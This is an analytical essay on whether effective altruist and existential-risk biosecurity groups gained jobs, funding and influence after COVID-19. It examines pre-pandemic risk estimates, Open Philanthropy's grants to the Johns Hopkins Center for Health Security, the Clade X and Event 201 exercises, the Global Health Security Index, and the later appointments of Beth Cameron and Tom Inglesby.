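# Whether effective altruist and existential-risk biosecurity groups gained standing from COVID-19

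## The community, its warnings before 2020, and how to measure standing

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. It grew up around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosopher Toby Ord had started Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to the charities they judge most effective. The movement first focused on global poverty. Many members later turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These members came to rank pandemics near the top, next to advanced artificial intelligence. That brought them into biosecurity, a field much older than EA.

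Biosecurity covers measures against natural, accidental or deliberate harm from biological agents, though usage varies. *Biosecurity*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses the term broadly for practices that manage risks from viruses, bacteria and toxins. *Human security as biosecurity*, a pandemic-era scholarly article, calls the term "nebulous" and distinguishes it from biosafety, narrowly meaning the protection of laboratory workers and their surroundings, and from bioterrorism, the deliberate use of biological agents as weapons.

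Before 2020, a small network of people interested in effective altruism and existential risk wrote about pandemics, advised governments on them and paid others to do the same. They commonly warned that the world was not ready. Whether being right brought them jobs, money, attention or policy changes once COVID-19 came depends first on who they were and what they had predicted.

### Who gave the warnings

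The smallest circle consists of EA-led groups, which members of the movement founded or run. One is 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford is harder to classify because the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, before the movement had a name. But Ord worked there, as did Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' long guide to the worst biological risks, so the institute effectively belonged to this circle until it closed in 2024.

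EA-funded expert centres did not necessarily share the movement's outlook. Most of their EA funding came from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It supported the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose staff ran pandemic exercises for officials, and the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. Physicians, public health specialists and former officials lead such work, and most of them had careers in the field before effective altruists took an interest in it.

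A much larger set of organizations outside both groups shared their worry but owed the movement little or nothing. The obvious example is the Gates Foundation, whose co-founder warned of a pandemic in a widely watched 2015 talk. Another is CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases.

Standing gained in one of these circles does not fully carry over to the others. If a physician from Johns Hopkins takes a White House post, the physician and the centre both gain, but the movement gains only indirectly, as a funder that chose well. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen established biosecurity experts anonymously for 80,000 Hours. They heard a good deal about the distance between the movement and the rest of the field. One expert said that much of the best work comes from people whom most effective altruists have never heard of. Another complained that the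 movement's biosecurity community was prone to groupthink and poorly understood why established institutions work as they do. These interviews took place some years after the outbreak, so the circles evidently remained separate after COVID-19.

### What they warned of

Existential-risk researchers wrote about pandemics for almost two decades before COVID-19, and from the start they worried more about laboratories than about animal markets. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly by probability, but cautioned against reading much into the order. A genetically engineered biological agent ranked fifth, behind risks that included nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom feared a virus that combined a long latent period with high mortality, and pointed to Australian researchers who had accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus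 while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. Naturally occurring disease came ninth. Bostrom considered past plagues and influenzas "mere ripples" on this scale, and gave natural disease only a few lines, but did note that travel, the food trade and city life may have made a global pandemic more likely than ever before.

The astronomer Martin Rees, later a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, first wrote about a similar hazard in 2002. He offered a public bet that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021 (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. The wording excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise.

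In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, in the same month as Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, brought together 25 experts on dangers that included biological weapons. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what the conference participants thought the chances were of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers for the single biggest pandemic of each type:

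| Type of pandemic | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one was forty times as likely to cause human extinction. COVID-19 belongs in the top left cell, an outcome they thought more likely than not. The survey was informal and sampled only people attending a conference on catastrophe, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with a grain of salt.

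Nine years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), two researchers at the same institute, tried to do better by building simple models of the extinction risk from bioweapons and laboratory work in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. One model started with a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a global pandemic from an American laboratory accident, taken from an existing risk assessment. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and quadrupled it to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Then they assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential, a figure they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

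Another of their models extrapolated from past attacks. Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *N* people is proportional to *N* raised to a negative power. With an exponent of −0.5, an attack has a chance of (5 billion)<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 1 in 70,000, of killing more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that deadly lead to extinction, the risk is about 1.4 in a million a year, or 0.014% a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offered these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses. They concluded that even such small risks justify more spending, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

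Ord's book *The Precipice* appeared in Britain on 5 March 2020, when the virus was already spreading in Europe. Ord estimated the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put the chance from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times as high. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview that 80,000 Hours released the same week, covers the reasons for these estimates.

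The low number is based on humanity's track record. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, about two in a billion, so the true natural risk must be far lower. Ord granted that the argument fits pandemics imperfectly, because modern conditions differ from past ones, but he thought that medicine, quarantine and a widely scattered population offset the new dangers enough to keep the estimate roughly the same.

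No such record constrains estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens, and Ord bases his case for the high number on intention. Evolution favours germs that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a cult bent on extinction would select for lethality. Ord attributed little of the risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities, because the products differ too little from wild strains to kill everyone.

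The figure of 1 in 30 is more than 200 times what the power-law model for terrorism yields over a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that models built on historical data leave out the main source of future danger, which is cheaper and easier biotechnology. That omission explains some of the gap, and the rest is Ord's judgement. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that Ord had not sufficiently supported either estimate.

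### How far COVID-19 bore them out

Some readers took the timing of *The Precipice* as prophecy. In *Book review The Precipice*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that Ord was "a true prophet" who had spent years warning that humankind was unprepared for disasters such as pandemics, only to lose his book tour to one. The joke is fair to the book's warning about preparedness. Ord had complained, for instance, that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. A world that spent so little on the worst diseases could well be unready for a lesser one, and it was. Rees and Pinker, who disagreed about nearly everything else in their bet, agreed that the world had been unprepared.

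Ord told a reporter in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Lewis took the same view in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. The article uses that term for events severe enough to threaten civilisation and suggests, as a rough marker, the death of 10% of humanity, which in 2020 meant nearly 800 million people. Ord later put the toll of COVID-19 at more than 25 million, about a thirtieth of that threshold.

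A laboratory origin would change this assessment somewhat. Rees and Pinker put off settling their bet in January 2021 because they could not rule one out. In 2022, Matt Ridley reported in The Spectator, they agreed that Rees would win if two of eleven named public health agencies declared a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, expected Pinker to win on those terms because none of the agencies had said so. *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's 2024 reassessment, described credible investigations as about evenly split on the question and named gain-of-function research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him when writing the book. This is in slight tension with the interview of March 2020, though the two statements are compatible if an extreme pandemic can fall well short of extinction. A proven leak would support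 the warning about accidents, but the weapon built to kill everyone, which accounts for most of the 1 in 30, would remain as speculative as before.

Specialists disagree about how much a natural pandemic reveals about an engineered one. One of Franz and Alexanian's experts called it a misconception that any biological weapon would do what COVID-19 did, since nature can still produce pathogens that people can't, and weapons programmes have mostly struggled. Another thought the distinction was exaggerated for practical purposes, because the same systems respond to small and large outbreaks, and failing to control a small outbreak is the most likely route to a large one. On the second view, COVID-19 was a fair test of the defences that existential-risk researchers care about, whatever its origin.

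The pandemic confirmed the effective altruist and existential-risk groups' warning that the world was unprepared, but everybody else in the field had also given that warning. A minister looking in 2020 for someone who had said so could choose from hundreds of epidemiologists and health officials. Only an engineered pathogen would have singled out the people who had made that threat their main concern.

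### Panic and neglect

People who work on epidemics expect attention to rise after one and then fall. Specialists call this the cycle of panic and neglect, and by 2017 the World Bank had used the phrase in the title of a report on preparedness. An outbreak frightens governments into emergency spending. Once it ends, other needs compete for the budget, and preparedness is hard to defend because the epidemics it prevents are never seen. Funding shrinks, staff leave, and defences are weak again when the next outbreak comes.

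Ord told Axios that the neglect was a kind of amnesia. He said people learn by trial and error, but only while the last error is fresh, perhaps for a couple of election cycles, which is too short for a once-in-a-century event. Lewis argued that protection against the worst pandemics benefits every country and future generations, so no single government has reason to pay its full value. The United States alone still planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, though Lewis thought that only a small part of such spending addressed the most extreme risks.

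When COVID-19 struck, biosecurity specialists planned for the cycle of panic and neglect. According to Ord, their main strategy was to make sure that new programmes covered many possible pandemics, not just a repeat of the last one, and to ring-fence the money before memories faded. Ord thinks the panic stage never properly came, because spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States. If he is right, a group's small gains after 2020 may reflect this weak spending rather than a loss of trust in the group.

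### Standing and its tests

Standing is the ability to get posts, money, a hearing or policies because others trust one's judgement. Trust is hard to observe, but four of its effects are easier to see. *Roles* are positions with some authority, such as a job in a ministry or a seat on an official advisory body. *Funding* is money that governments, foundations or individual donors choose to give. A grant from Open Philanthropy to an EA-led group shows trust within the movement but is weak evidence of trust outside it. *Access* is a hearing from decision-makers, such as an invitation to testify or regular meetings with officials. *Adopted policy* is a law, rule or budget that contains what the group asked for. It matters most of the four and is the hardest to credit to anyone, since many people have usually contributed to a successful proposal.

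A gain in one of these channels after 2020 does not show that COVID-19 caused it, still less that the groups gained because their warnings had proved right. The first check is whether the gain began before the pandemic. The pandemic did not cause an adviser's appointment that was under way in 2019, or the growth of a grant programme that was already expanding at the same rate.

Standing from before the pandemic can also explain a later gain. Someone who had served two presidents before 2020 was likely to serve a third, so the fair comparison is with the post that person would have had without the pandemic. A newcomer's rise is better evidence of the pandemic's effect, though newcomers also rise for other reasons, such as a friend in office or a change of governing party.

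Governments in 2020 and 2021 urgently needed people who understood infectious disease, so they may have appointed experts who had warned of a pandemic for their competence rather than for the warning. Such demand raises the standing of the whole profession, including those who had predicted nothing. Evidence that the warning itself made the difference could be an official citing it as a reason for the appointment, or a group with a record of warnings faring better than similar groups without one. Such evidence is rare, and without it the safer interpretation is that the pandemic made the expertise more valuable.

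The final test is whether a gain lasts, given the cycle of panic and neglect. A task force that closes when the emergency ends, or a budget line that the next government cancels, is a real gain while it lasts, but it reflects temporary alarm more than settled trust in the people who warned early. A post that survives a change of government is stronger evidence of standing, as is a rule that officials still enforce after the public loses interest.

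## Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative: advisers who went to the White House

In 2021 senior staff from two expert centres that Open Philanthropy had financed before the pandemic went to work at the White House. Beth Cameron, who ran the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), joined the National Security Council, the president's staff for security and foreign policy. Tom Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, went first to the health department and then to the White House team handling COVID-19. The appointments were highly visible evidence that Open Philanthropy had backed people whom governments would want. How much Cameron and Inglesby owed these posts to the pandemic depends on their standing before it and on how well their centres advised during it.

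### What the grants paid for

The Johns Hopkins centre was founded in 1998, more than a decade before effective altruism had a name. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded it $16 million over three years, the funder's largest biosecurity grant up to then. Open Philanthropy made the grant because it thought hardly anyone was working specifically on globally catastrophic biological risks, and few people did independent policy research or advocacy on biosecurity of any kind.

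The funder expected the grant, worth $5.3 million a year, to raise the centre's yearly budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The budget would grow by only $2.7 million, apparently because about half of the grant would replace other income. About $1.5 million a year would free staff from projects they considered less important, and another $1.3 million would replace support the centre had received from UPMC, a medical centre in Pittsburgh, before it moved to Johns Hopkins. The rest would pay for project costs and new staff, including a communications director. On these figures, a single donor would cover two thirds of the centre's spending.

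Open Philanthropy thought the centre had a strong effect on policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Washington worried a great deal about biological weapons. That period included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Open Philanthropy saw less clear evidence of impact since then. It blamed tight funding, fading government interest and the centre's reliance on government grants and contracts, which took up senior staff's time and made candid advice harder to give. It counted as strengths that former staff had gone on to government jobs and that officials still came to the centre for advice. The centre therefore already had ties to government by 2017.

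Open Philanthropy, the centre's funder, cared most about the worst pandemics and knew that the centre gave them lower priority. The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on them. Open Philanthropy accepted the rest as useful groundwork because small and large outbreaks require much the same systems.

A second large grant followed in September 2019, three months before the first reports from Wuhan. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists it as $20.2 million over three years, partly for a fellowship, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had co-written the Oxford estimates of extinction risk from bioweapons two years earlier, handled the grant for Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave another $10 million over three years, and two smaller grants for student scholarships came to less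 than half a million dollars.

The main grants averaged about $5.3 million, $6.7 million and $3.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy revised the 2019 figure in July 2022, so some of that money may have come during the pandemic. Other donors may also have contributed afterwards. But the big increase in Open Philanthropy's support came before COVID-19, and its next main grant was half the size.

### Two rehearsals

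The centre had long used tabletop exercises to get officials' attention. In these, prominent people play decision-makers in an invented crisis and argue over what to do as it worsens. Open Philanthropy paid for two exercises shortly before the pandemic.

The Clade X exercise took place in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018. Ten players acted as the president's advisers in a series of National Security Council meetings. Most had held similar posts in real life. A former head of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) played the head of the CDC, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader. Sun (2018) covered the exercise for The Washington Post in *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. In the scenario, a new respiratory virus broke out in Frankfurt and Caracas, killing about one in ten of the people it infected. Players had to decide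 whether to ban flights, send troops to help Jordan and give officials the first vaccines. The president, who stayed offstage, kept overruling them for short-term political reasons.

The virus turned out to be a weapon made by a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population. The group had added genes from Nipah, a rare virus that damages the brain, to a common respiratory virus. By the end of the scenario, the virus had killed 150 million people, 15 million of them in the United States. The scenario therefore resembled the danger that worried Bostrom and Ord far more than it resembled COVID-19. Still, the toll was about 2% of humanity, well short of the 10% Lewis suggested as a marker for a global catastrophe.

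In *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), the centre asked the United States to develop the ability to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months. It also called for a stronger public health system, a plan for using every hospital and clinic in a catastrophe, a sustainable system for global health security, and a national security community ready for infectious disease. Only one of the six goals, an international strategy on research that increases pandemic risks, dealt mainly with laboratories.

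About 150 invited guests watched Clade X, including officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress. *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a version that Inglesby ran for one of the think tank's commissions. The players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials. NTI took another version to Capitol Hill. The centre and its allies clearly had access to policymakers before COVID-19.

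They had less success with policy. A week before Clade X, the White House official who would have led the response to a pandemic left the administration, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, disbanded the official's team in a reorganisation. The players at Clade X all agreed that the response should be coordinated by a single senior official whom the president listened to. Cameron, who had held a senior health security post at the National Security Council under Barack Obama, was in the audience. She told Sun that if a similar outbreak happened the next day, the cabinet would have no experience of dealing with a major one.

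Event 201 followed in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation as co-hosts. Its 15 players came mostly from business and public health. They included George Gao, head of China's disease control agency, and managers from Lufthansa, Marriott and UPS. The virus this time was natural. The centre's account, *Event 201*, describes a new coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, spreads through crowded cities and travels by air to the rest of the world. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead.

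The exercise's resemblance to the pandemic drew wide attention, and conspiracy theorists took it as proof of a plot. On 24 January 2020 the centre issued a *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) to explain that it had predicted nothing and that its assumptions did not match the new virus. The exercise's fact sheet (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019) gave the invented virus a fatality rate of 7% among cases and had each patient infect 1.74 others on average. The real virus spread more easily and killed a much smaller share of the people it infected. A vaccine also arrived within the first year, which the exercise had assumed was impossible.

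Choosing a coronavirus was sensible, given that SARS, a related disease, had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The choice shows foresight in that the centre knew which families of virus to worry about, but specialists elsewhere knew this too.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations from Event 201 on 17 January, when the outbreak still seemed mostly confined to Wuhan. Several held up well, including the calls for larger stockpiles and for factories that could produce vaccines quickly. The organizations also asked governments to fight misinformation and to plan with companies for using their logistics. Their advice to keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic, which was disputed within weeks, was a response to border closures in past outbreaks that they considered unjustified.

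### The centre's advice in early 2020

The centre told governments early to prepare. On 31 January 2020, when there were fewer than 10,000 confirmed cases worldwide, Inglesby (2020) argued in *How to Prepare for a Coronavirus Pandemic* that containment might well fail and that countries should start preparing for that immediately. He called for funding for every serious vaccine candidate and for production at several sites around the world, since any country that made the vaccine alone would be under pressure to serve its own people first. He also called for mass production of rapid tests and a reliable supply of masks, gowns and gloves for hospitals. He thought a vaccine could take about a year if everything went right, and American regulators authorised the first in December. He acknowledged that the disease might turn out to be mild.

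Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at the centre, made a similar argument to a House of Representatives panel on 5 February, in testimony the centre published as *The Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020). She told members to plan for a global pandemic and pointed out that most other countries were testing only people who had travelled to China, so they would miss local spread. The panel's chairman, Ami Bera, was one of the members of Congress who had played in the think tank's version of Clade X.

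Many eminent specialists were saying the opposite. Szabo (2020) collected their statements for Kaiser Health News in *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus…Until It Was Too Late*. William Schaffner of Vanderbilt University called the risk to Americans trivial in late January. On 2 March Paul Offit, who had led the development of a rotavirus vaccine, still could not imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage of seasonal flu. Nicole Lurie, who had run federal health preparedness under Obama, thought that people who mainly feared bioterrorism had trouble believing that nature could do as much harm.

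The centre's staff do not seem to have made the mistake Lurie described, even though they had just staged Clade X. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician there, had led a 2018 project on what makes a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and its report singled out respiratory viruses that carry their genes as RNA. The new virus was one of these. Adalja began blogging about it on 20 January and soon concluded that nobody could contain it.

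The centre did much less well on specific measures. Nuzzo asked Congress to end the policy of refusing visas to travellers from China and quarantining returning Americans, arguing that it was unlikely to keep the virus out and might make the country less safe. Adalja later dismissed the same measures as "window dressing". They were largely right about the United States, where the virus got in anyway. But their advice was based on a leaky American travel ban, and was a poor guide to what a determined government could achieve. New Zealand and Vietnam closed their borders early, imposed strict controls at home, and kept local outbreaks small for a long time.

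In 2021 some effective altruists argued over how harshly to judge the centre. The critics cited a lecture from the end of February 2020 in which Adalja said that no country could contain the virus and that it would be going overboard for healthy people to wear masks. They also said that the centre's experts advised against home-made masks in early March, but reversed this advice by the end of the month, and were still not discouraging travel on 6 March. The critics thought these experts had a duty to challenge official advice because they were in the news so often that spring. Many people without credentials had worked out by the first week of March that masks made sense.

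The centre's defenders thought it mattered less whether the centre was right about masks than whether it did better than the other organisations officials listened to. It could make serious mistakes in February, they argued, and still improve the response if the alternatives were worse. They also thought it unfair to judge the whole staff by Adalja, when Inglesby had been pressing for more protective equipment since January. One defender, who had worked at Open Philanthropy when it first funded the centre, admitted to bias.

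By the defenders' standard, the centre did fairly well. It was weeks ahead of many specialists on the need to prepare, and its errors were common ones. The CDC told healthy people for months that they did not need masks, as FactCheck.org recounted in *COVID-19 Face Mask Advice, Explained* (2020), and changed its advice only in April. Adalja told Szabo that the earlier advice came from influenza research, in which masks had seemed not to work. The World Health Organization (WHO) also opposed travel restrictions.

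But this defence does not fit well with the reasons for the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy had paid to make the centre less dependent on government, partly so that it could speak more candidly. An independent centre is most useful when the official view is wrong, but on masks and borders this one mostly repeated the official view. The mistakes don't seem to have harmed the centre in Washington, perhaps because officials had made the same ones.

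### The index that put America first

Inglesby's and Cameron's organisations jointly issued one prominent warning, which caused them more public trouble than the advice on masks. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre and NTI published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, describes a framework of 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and political and social risks.

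The index mainly showed poor preparedness, with an average score of 40.2 overall and 26.4 for health systems. Nuzzo gave Congress these figures in February 2020 and told members that no country was fully prepared. But the index also ranked the United States first, with 83.5, and Britain second. Both went on to have some of the worst early death tolls among rich countries.

At a press conference on 26 February 2020, Donald Trump told reporters that the country was "very, very ready", according to the White House transcript. He then held up a chart of the best-prepared countries and credited it to Johns Hopkins. The American Presidency Project records him reading out the top ten. The ranking came with a warning that no country was ready, but Trump used it as evidence that the United States was. Its makers' work had reached the president, though hardly in the way they wanted.

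*The U.S. and COVID-19*, the GHS Index's reply that spring, argued that a high rank among badly prepared countries did not mean adequate preparation, and that capacity does little good if leaders don't use it. It also listed weaknesses that the headline score had hidden. The United States ranked 175th out of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. Its score fell to 76.8 on a version limited to indicators relevant to COVID-19.

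The reply has some merit, but it is also a substantial concession. If a country can score zero on public trust and still rank first overall, either the weights were wrong or the total did not measure how well a country would cope. Critics among effective altruists also found odd scoring choices, such as giving countries credit for avoiding travel restrictions.

Researchers soon tested the scores against deaths, mostly using the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If better-prepared countries lose fewer people, *r* should be clearly negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, a study of deaths up to July 2020, found an *r* of 0.31 for the index, a weak link and, if anything, in the wrong direction. It found a similar 0.37 for the separate assessments that WHO uses. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus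 pandemic responses* based its conclusion on the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that by 2022 most published tests had found that the index failed, and that several of them had linked higher scores to more deaths.

The result depends on when one looks. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and Britain over time:

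| Period | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 (better-prepared countries lost more people) |
| End of 2020 | none |
| July 2021 | −0.55 (better-prepared countries lost fewer) |

Such a reversal has plausible explanations. The virus reached rich, well-connected countries first, and those countries have older populations and count their dead more carefully. Their advantages, including early supplies of vaccine, took longer to have an effect. This restores some of the index's credibility as a measure of long-run capacity, but it doesn't vindicate the American ranking, because Goldschmidt's sample leaves out the United States and a small group of European countries can't show whether the index holds for all 195.

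The index was therefore right that the world was unprepared, as most of the field already believed, but misleading about which countries were best prepared. The ranking was its more original contribution, and it was wrong early in the pandemic, when governments most needed guidance. Despite this poor showing, people who had worked on the index went into government.

### The appointments

Cameron returned first. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, the heads of NTI announced that the incoming Biden administration had asked her to rebuild the National Security Council's Office of Global Health Security and Biodefense as its senior director. They praised the foresight of her work at NTI and named the index as an example.

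Cameron had held the same title before NTI hired her. According to NTI's *Beth Cameron, PhD*, she worked on threat reduction at the State Department from 2003 to 2010 and at the Defense Department until 2013. She then became senior director for global health security and biodefense at the National Security Council, where she helped launch the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' defences against disease. She returned to the job in 2021, again under a Democratic president and with many of the same colleagues.

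The pandemic did more to bring back the office than to secure Cameron's appointment. COVID-19 made the 2018 reorganisation look reckless and gave any new president a strong reason to reverse it. Without the virus, Biden might have left health security as a minor part of another team. If he had wanted a separate office anyway, Cameron would have been an obvious person to run it. Her appointment fits the pattern of officials who earn their standing in government, maintain it at a think tank while the other party is in power, and use it again when their own side returns.

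Judging by his published biographies, Inglesby had never been an official of that kind, but he had advised the federal government. WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby* lists him as chair of a board of scientific advisers at the CDC from 2010 to 2019, and as a member of committees for the departments of Health, Defense and Homeland Security. During 2020 he advised the governor of Maryland on COVID-19 and then joined Biden's transition team, on which Cameron also served.

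According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021), Inglesby was a senior policy adviser on COVID-19 in the health secretary's office during 2021. On 20 December, as the Omicron variant spread, he moved to the White House on a temporary assignment. He became senior adviser for testing in January 2022 and had planned from the start to return to the centre that spring.

The pandemic clearly made a difference to Inglesby's position. It created the need for a White House adviser on testing, and the job took him from giving advice to having some responsibility for a national programme. It is less clear whether his warnings got him the job. The health secretary, Xavier Becerra, praised his reputation in public health and preparedness, and above all his speed in judging new data. Those are reasons to hire any competent specialist in an emergency, including one who had never predicted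 a pandemic. Becerra didn't mention Clade X, Event 201 or the January 2020 article.

Other people with ties to the two centres also took office. Avril Haines, who had taken part in Event 201 and sat on NTI's biosecurity advisory group, became director of national intelligence in January 2021. Her earlier posts under Obama, as deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency and deputy national security adviser, are more than enough to explain the appointment. The pandemic probably did more for the career of Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at the Johns Hopkins centre who had worried publicly about the virus from the first days of January 2020. In 2021 she became associate director of a new centre for outbreak forecasting at the CDC. The post had not existed before COVID-19, and Rivers had not previously held a government rank comparable to Cameron's or Haines's.

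The biographies in *Clade X* show that two of the exercise's players had already moved from these organisations into government. Tara O'Toole ran the Johns Hopkins centre under an earlier name, when it still belonged to UPMC, and then became an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Margaret Hamburg was NTI's founding vice president for biological matters before she led the Food and Drug Administration. Both moves happened under Obama, years before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the centre. Since the centre had once placed its director in government without a pandemic, it could expect to do so again.

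Party also affected the timing of the appointments. The need for expertise was greatest in the spring of 2020, but Cameron and Inglesby got federal posts only when Democrats took over. The previous administration could have hired them sooner if it had wanted its critics' knowledge badly enough. Inglesby's work for Maryland, which had a Republican governor, suggests that party didn't always prevent such appointments, but having been right doesn't by itself explain any of the federal ones.

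COVID-19 played a real but limited part in these appointments. It made the advisers' existing skills more valuable, created a few new jobs and led to the restoration of an old office. Most of those appointed were already among the people a Democratic president would draw on. Open Philanthropy can fairly claim to have kept some of them well funded when government interest was low, which was one purpose of the 2017 grant. The movement's warnings about extinction, and the ideas behind them, had no visible part in anyone's appointment.

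It is even harder to credit the centres with policy. The United States produced a vaccine within a year, as Clade X had recommended in 2018, but Szabo attributes the speed to federal scientists who had studied coronaviruses for years and started work on a vaccine within days of a meeting on 10 January 2020. The restored White House office is closer to something the centres had asked for, since the players at Clade X had wanted a strong coordinator and Cameron herself rebuilt the team.

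### Where they stand in 2026

Neither Inglesby nor Cameron stayed in government. Inglesby returned to Baltimore, and WHO's biography still described him as the centre's director in May 2026. Cameron moved from the council to the US Agency for International Development, where she was a senior adviser on health security, and then to Brown University, according to her Just Security profile. She is now a professor there and advises its Pandemic Center, which Nuzzo directs. Federal preparedness offices proved less durable and emptied after Trump returned to power in 2025.

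The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has kept much of its audience in government and the press. It lists regular health security meetings for Congress, including one in September 2024 where Inglesby and Rivers discussed mpox on a panel with senior federal health officials. Its *Media Mentions* (2025) shows Adalja and Rivers commenting on vaccines and flu in national outlets through November of that year. The fellowship that Open Philanthropy supported in 2019 is still running, and Pandora Report's *Future-Proofing Biosecurity* (2026) describes a visit by this year's fellows to the United Nations in Geneva.

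Some of the pandemic's benefit seems to have gone to new institutions. In *Impact Report 2025* (2026), Brown's centre counted more than 6,000 media mentions of its work. It competes for attention with the older centre at Johns Hopkins, and two of the Brown centre's leading figures became known through their work at Johns Hopkins and NTI.

NTI has also kept developing the index. In 2026 it published a version for Africa, and in October ambassadors, American officials and philanthropists met at its offices to discuss how the scores could guide spending as foreign aid changes. The ranking predicted deaths poorly, but it is now used to show governments and donors which gaps to fill, which is closer to what its makers intended in 2019.

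## CEPI and the foundations behind it

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases that might cause the next epidemic. Several governments, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome launched it in 2017. Its founders had warned of a pandemic at least as publicly as anyone in effective altruism, and they already had money and access to prime ministers. How they fared after 2020 is a rough guide to how much a pandemic can raise the standing of people who warned of one and have strong institutions behind them.

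### Ebola and Bill Gates's warning

The Ebola epidemic that swept West Africa in 2014 and 2015 killed more than 11,300 people before anyone had an effective vaccine, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Global coalition aims to outpace epidemics with new vaccines*. Canadian government scientists had protected monkeys with a promising candidate by 2005, but companies saw little market in a disease that had only ever struck a few hundred people at a time, mostly in poor countries. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked very well, but by then the epidemic was already dying down.

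Gates gave his best-known warning in March 2015, at the TED conference in Vancouver. He said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus, not a war. The world had been lucky with Ebola, which does not spread through the air and usually puts people in bed by the time they are contagious. The next virus might leave its carriers feeling well enough to board a plane, and it could come from nature or from terrorists. Gates asked for better health systems in poor countries, a reserve corps of medical staff, joint planning with the military, regular exercises and more research on vaccines.

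Gates's warning described COVID-19 better than most of what existential-risk researchers had written. He named the kind of germ, the feature that would make it hard to stop, and a death toll that the pandemic later exceeded. But he gave no date, and epidemiologists had given similar warnings about influenza for years.

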